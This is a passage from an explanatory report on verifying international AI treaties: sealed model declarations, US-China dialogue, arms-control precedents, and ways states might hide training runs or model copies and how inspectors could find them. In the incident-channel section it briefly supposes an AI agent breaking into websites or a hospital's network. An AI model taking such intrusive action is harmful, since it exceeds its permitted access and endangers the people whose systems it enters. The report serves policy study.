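The random number prevents guessing. If a record contained only one of 30 training sites, one of 365 completion dates and one of 180 compute figures, there would be about two million possible records. An ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched. Adding a 256-bit random number to each record creates too many combinations for any computer to try.

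Sealing would make it much harder to alter a false declaration later. If inspectors learned in 2029 that a country had owned a certain model in 2027, they could ask the country to open the record it had sealed in 2027. If the country had omitted the model, it could not add the model without changing the final hash, so its partner could prove the omission even though nobody had been able to read the original declaration.

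A dishonest country might prepare for this by sealing several contradictory records of one model and opening whichever suited it. To prevent that, each record could have a fixed number, and the partner could choose some at random to open. By the earlier formula, if 5 per cent of the records were false, opening 59 records would give the partner about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. The country would have to reveal those 59 records earlier than it might like.

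Publishing the hash of a model would not reveal its weights, which are too large to guess, but it would help thieves. Anyone selling a stolen copy could use the hash to prove to buyers that the copy was genuine. Hashing the weights together with a secret random number solves this, but inspectors who found a copy on an undeclared server could then identify it only if they had the secret number too.

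### Would a declaration help thieves or attackers?

Knowing where a missile is does not help anyone steal it, but a list of the buildings that hold a valuable model's weights would be useful to hackers at any time, and stealing the weights would give them the model. They could also use the test results to work out which model was most worth stealing.

Baker and his colleagues distinguish between declarations of use, which contain a company's most valuable secrets, and declarations of ownership, which mostly show where the chips are. They acknowledge that an enemy could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that states could also deter attacks or shield their data centres.

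The precedent is less reassuring for data centres, which cannot move. The two countries could risk revealing their bases partly because some of their missiles were at sea or out on trucks. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in declaring sites, because other countries could more easily disable the chips there if their owner broke the treaty. But a government that expected to be accused of a violation would see the register as a target list.

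However, Scher and colleagues argue that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth of that size. Declaring a large site's coordinates would therefore do a country little harm. Declaring the coordinates of small sites would do more harm, and declaring where weights are stored would do the most.

An international register would be a target for hackers. In 2018, the Dutch government said it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack into the OPCW's network from a car parked beside its headquarters in The Hague. At the time, the OPCW was investigating the Novichok attack in Salisbury. If a central office held only hashes and totals, and companies kept the full records for inspectors to read on site, a breach of the office would expose much less.

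### What the United States and China have agreed

In late September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcements' passages on AI do not commit either side to declare its models, chips or training runs.

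Most of the channel's rules had yet to be set. The Greek trade publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He expected one likely trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.

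Separately from its database, New START required a country to take steps, such as giving advance information, if it decided that its own actions might look ambiguous, according to the U.S. State Department. The other side could not trigger this duty. An AI incident channel would rely on the same kind of self-reporting, but without a database. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a warning might give the model's commercial name, but Chinese officials would have no shared record showing which version was involved or who else was using it.

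In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported the same plan. If the exchange led to common tests, the test entry in a record like Tern 4's would mean the same thing in both countries. But Bessent did not promise to share test results or a list of the models tested.

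The two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen later that month added only the unwritten understanding on military decisions. VOA reported that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Triolo was more hopeful that an incident channel could stay useful in a crisis, but thought its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected the sensitive information they sent through it.

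## How would anyone find a model that was never declared?

A sealed declaration can prove that a country left out a model, but only after somebody finds the model. Arms-control inspectors have faced the same problem with weapons. In the best-known violations, states left things off their declarations, and inspectors often learned that something was missing long before they found it.

### Iraq and North Korea

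Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq's account of the fuel was correct, so the inspectors reported no problem.

The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to declare any work on nuclear weapons. In April 1991 Iraq declared none. A defector then described large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, and American satellites helped inspectors look for them. On 28 June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away from a base near Fallujah while guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme nine days later. After Saddam Hussein's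 son-in-law defected in 1995, inspectors learned that in 1990 Iraq had also planned to make a bomb from its declared fuel before inspectors could raise the alarm.

North Korea's false declaration lasted only months. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and had laboratories analyse the particles. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the separation. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about:

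2^(t/14.3) − 1

In 1992, plutonium separated one, two or three years earlier would have had ratios of about 5, 10 and 16 per cent respectively. A single separation should have left only one ratio, but the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong but never established how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

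### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 27 production facilities and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The chemicals left the country in 2014 and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

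Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the start. They have raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 concern potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The OPCW (2024) also could not confirm what had happened to some of the weapons Syria had declared.

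The Syrian government's own attacks were further evidence that it had not declared everything. In 2017, three years after the declared chemicals were gone, it used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three other attacks in 2017, but it did not. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but inspectors still did not get into the hidden sites. In the OPCW's *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), the director-general described 11 years of obstruction.

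Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors to look. Besides the 26 locations that Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the rockets included the type used in Ghouta.

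In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions to its declaration. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification for Syrian munitions since 2014, according to *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a UN Security Council meeting. In early November, a team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA (2026).

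Even with the new government's help, Syria's list may never be complete. The government's foreign minister has blamed land mines, damaged sites and records that the old government hid or destroyed. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported the site to the OPCW. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a 100 per cent accurate declaration.

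Russia, an ally of the old government, told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had dragged the matter out for political reasons, but the weapons found in May are strong evidence against that. They also show the limits of what the OPCW could do. Its inspectors had known for more than a decade that the declaration had gaps, but they found these weapons only after the government changed.

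Wasil and colleagues describe two more hidden programmes in *Governing dual-use technologies*. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. Of these five programmes, only North Korea's was discovered mainly through the inspectors' own measurements.

### Wider declarations and challenge inspections

After the Iraq and North Korea cases, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's board approved the standard text in 1997, and more than 140 states now have a protocol in force. These states declare their nuclear material and also their uranium mines, the factories that make parts for enrichment machines, related research, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice,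 or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples like those that exposed North Korea.

To hide a bomb programme, a state would therefore have to falsify many declarations, and another country's export records might contradict one of them. But no state has to accept the protocol. North Korea never has, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site, while inspectors monitor the vehicles that leave. The state can also cover sensitive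 equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

In nearly 30 years, no member appears to have requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria. A government that asked for one might have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent. If the Council judges a request abusive, it can also make the government that asked pay for it.

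Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be too slow for AI, because an accused state could have five days' warning before inspectors enter. Nerve agents and plutonium leave residues that last much longer than that. In Syria, inspectors identified chemical warfare agents in the contents of decaying buried barrels. An operator could overwrite a disk holding a model's weights within hours, and sampling would not recover them. Inspectors would need records made before the challenge, such as the chip logs that Shavit proposed.

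### Hidden training runs

A model's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and satellites cannot detect them. But training a large model takes a building full of chips, enough electricity to power them, and staff to run the site.

Wasil and colleagues review ten verification methods, five of which a government could use without the suspect's permission: satellite and aerial images, reports from insiders, electricity data, customs records and records of large payments. They also suggest how a country might evade each one. It could pump a data centre's heat into a large body of water, place the building inside a power plant, buy chips through shell companies or keep the staff small. They argue that the methods would work best together, because one can cover another's weaknesses.

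Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre can be before such methods stop working. The table combines their figures with how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The times are based on chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, like those that trained the invented model Tern 4.

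| H100 chips | Power | What is visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 10 months | 8 years |

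Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but the kind of cooling plant normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a single study, in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records would help only a little, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a steady 10 megawatts or more.

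These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A country might generate its own power to stay off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A country might also build underwater. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says its detection methods would probably struggle to find well-secured underwater sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether such sites could train leading models, and whether heat, sound or images would expose them.

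Sales records offer another way to find undeclared models. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000, each able to perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that have never published what they own, but a government could hide its own chips among them.

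Insiders exposed much of what Iraq, Iran and the Soviet Union had hidden, and they might expose undeclared AI models too. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information brings in. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from its $415 million settlement in 2016. A government breaking a treaty would try to stop its engineers from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. Inspectors could interview only the staff they knew about, so interviews would be most useful at companies that also had declared work.

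The precedents suggest that a secret run on 100,000 chips could be found. It would need a large site, specialised equipment and many staff, as Iraq's programme did, and an AI treaty could give inspectors wider rights than they had in Iraq. A smaller run would be easier to hide, and the power needed for the same work keeps falling. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*. If that continued for three years, a site that needs 10 megawatts today could do the same work with about 2.4, well below the limit of the satellite study.

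Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Syria's experience suggests that such a search could take a long time, since its first declaration is still incomplete after 13 years.

A country could also hide a training run inside a declared data centre, as Iraq hid work at Tuwaitha. Chip logs would help in that case, because inspectors would already know which building to visit.

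### Hidden copies of a declared model

If a treaty required a country to delete a dangerous model and the country kept one copy on a disk, a satellite would have nothing to photograph. Copying a file also leaves no residue, whereas making plutonium leaves waste and isotopes that have to agree with the declared amount, which is partly why North Korea's declaration failed.

Inspectors would be more likely to notice the copy if it were in use. One running copy of the 800-gigabyte model would draw about as much power as an electric shower, but 10,000 copies would draw about 80 megawatts, enough for inspectors to use the methods for finding large data centres. A treaty meant to stop a country from secretly using a model throughout its economy or armed forces could therefore rely partly on evidence gathered from outside the country.

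That would meet the old American standard of detecting militarily significant violations, if only large-scale use were significant. But someone who wanted a model's help to design a weapon might need only one copy, and the precedents offer very little help in finding it. The best evidence would probably come from a person who had seen the copy, or from records of who had opened the original file. A government that planned to cheat could falsify the records or make the copy before the treaty took effect.

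### Stolen and published models

A plant can detect missing uranium when it next measures its stock, but a company whose weights are copied still has the originals, and may learn of the theft only from its network records or when the model appears elsewhere. The IAEA keeps a database of trafficking and other unauthorised uses of nuclear material, and an AI agreement could similarly require companies to report the thefts they discover. A government that had stolen a model would be unlikely to declare it, but the other parties would at least know from the company's report that the declared list no longer showed everyone who had the weights.

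The victim could also help recognise the model. An exact copy would match the model's declared hash, and a watermark might survive even if the thief altered the file. Both checks would require access to the stolen model or its answers, so they would be most useful against a thief who offered it to the public.

Anyone can download a published model, so nobody has to search for it. Casper and colleagues explain that a company that sells access to a private model can check its customers and watch for misuse, but nobody can do this centrally once the weights are published. They report that modified versions of published image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers find it hard even to study how far a published model has spread, and a list of the places that held one would be out of date immediately.

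A declaration could still serve as a warning. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best published models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading private ones. If a company declared a new private model that could help people make weapons, and the gap stayed the same, other governments would have up to a year to prepare before a published model had the same ability. But some developers publish their leading models straight away, and their declarations would give no warning unless they were required before release.

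The chemical convention's treatment of chlorine is probably the closest precedent. The convention bans using chlorine as a weapon but does not try to track every tank. Governments could similarly ban harmful uses of published models. But they would usually act only after harm had occurred, and they might not be able to find the person responsible.

### Small models with dangerous abilities

Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that smaller sites will therefore be enough, perhaps eventually including ones that use consumer graphics cards, which they left out of their analysis. If 100 H100s were enough for a dangerous model, the equipment would fit in a shipping container and draw about 100 kilowatts. Millions of medium-sized commercial customers each draw about that much. They cite an estimate that there were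 already 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of that size or larger worldwide in 2023. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

Biological weapons are a more useful comparison than missiles, because a laboratory can be small and much of its equipment has ordinary uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people by most accounts, and other governments still needed defectors to confirm it. A dozen engineers working on an undeclared model with a container of chips would be far less likely to include a defector.

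Some undeclared small models might still be found. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, so the company that runs the larger one might notice an unusual volume of questions. The first small model with a dangerous ability may also follow a large model with the same ability, which governments would have a better chance of finding. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions such as bans on some kinds of research could slow the fall in the computing needed to train such models. Research bans would be hard to enforce, though, because researchers can work out better training methods on a few chips.

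Two of the eight proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. A case from 1942 suggests why this might help. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably building a bomb. The disappearance of a dozen AI researchers would be much harder to notice.
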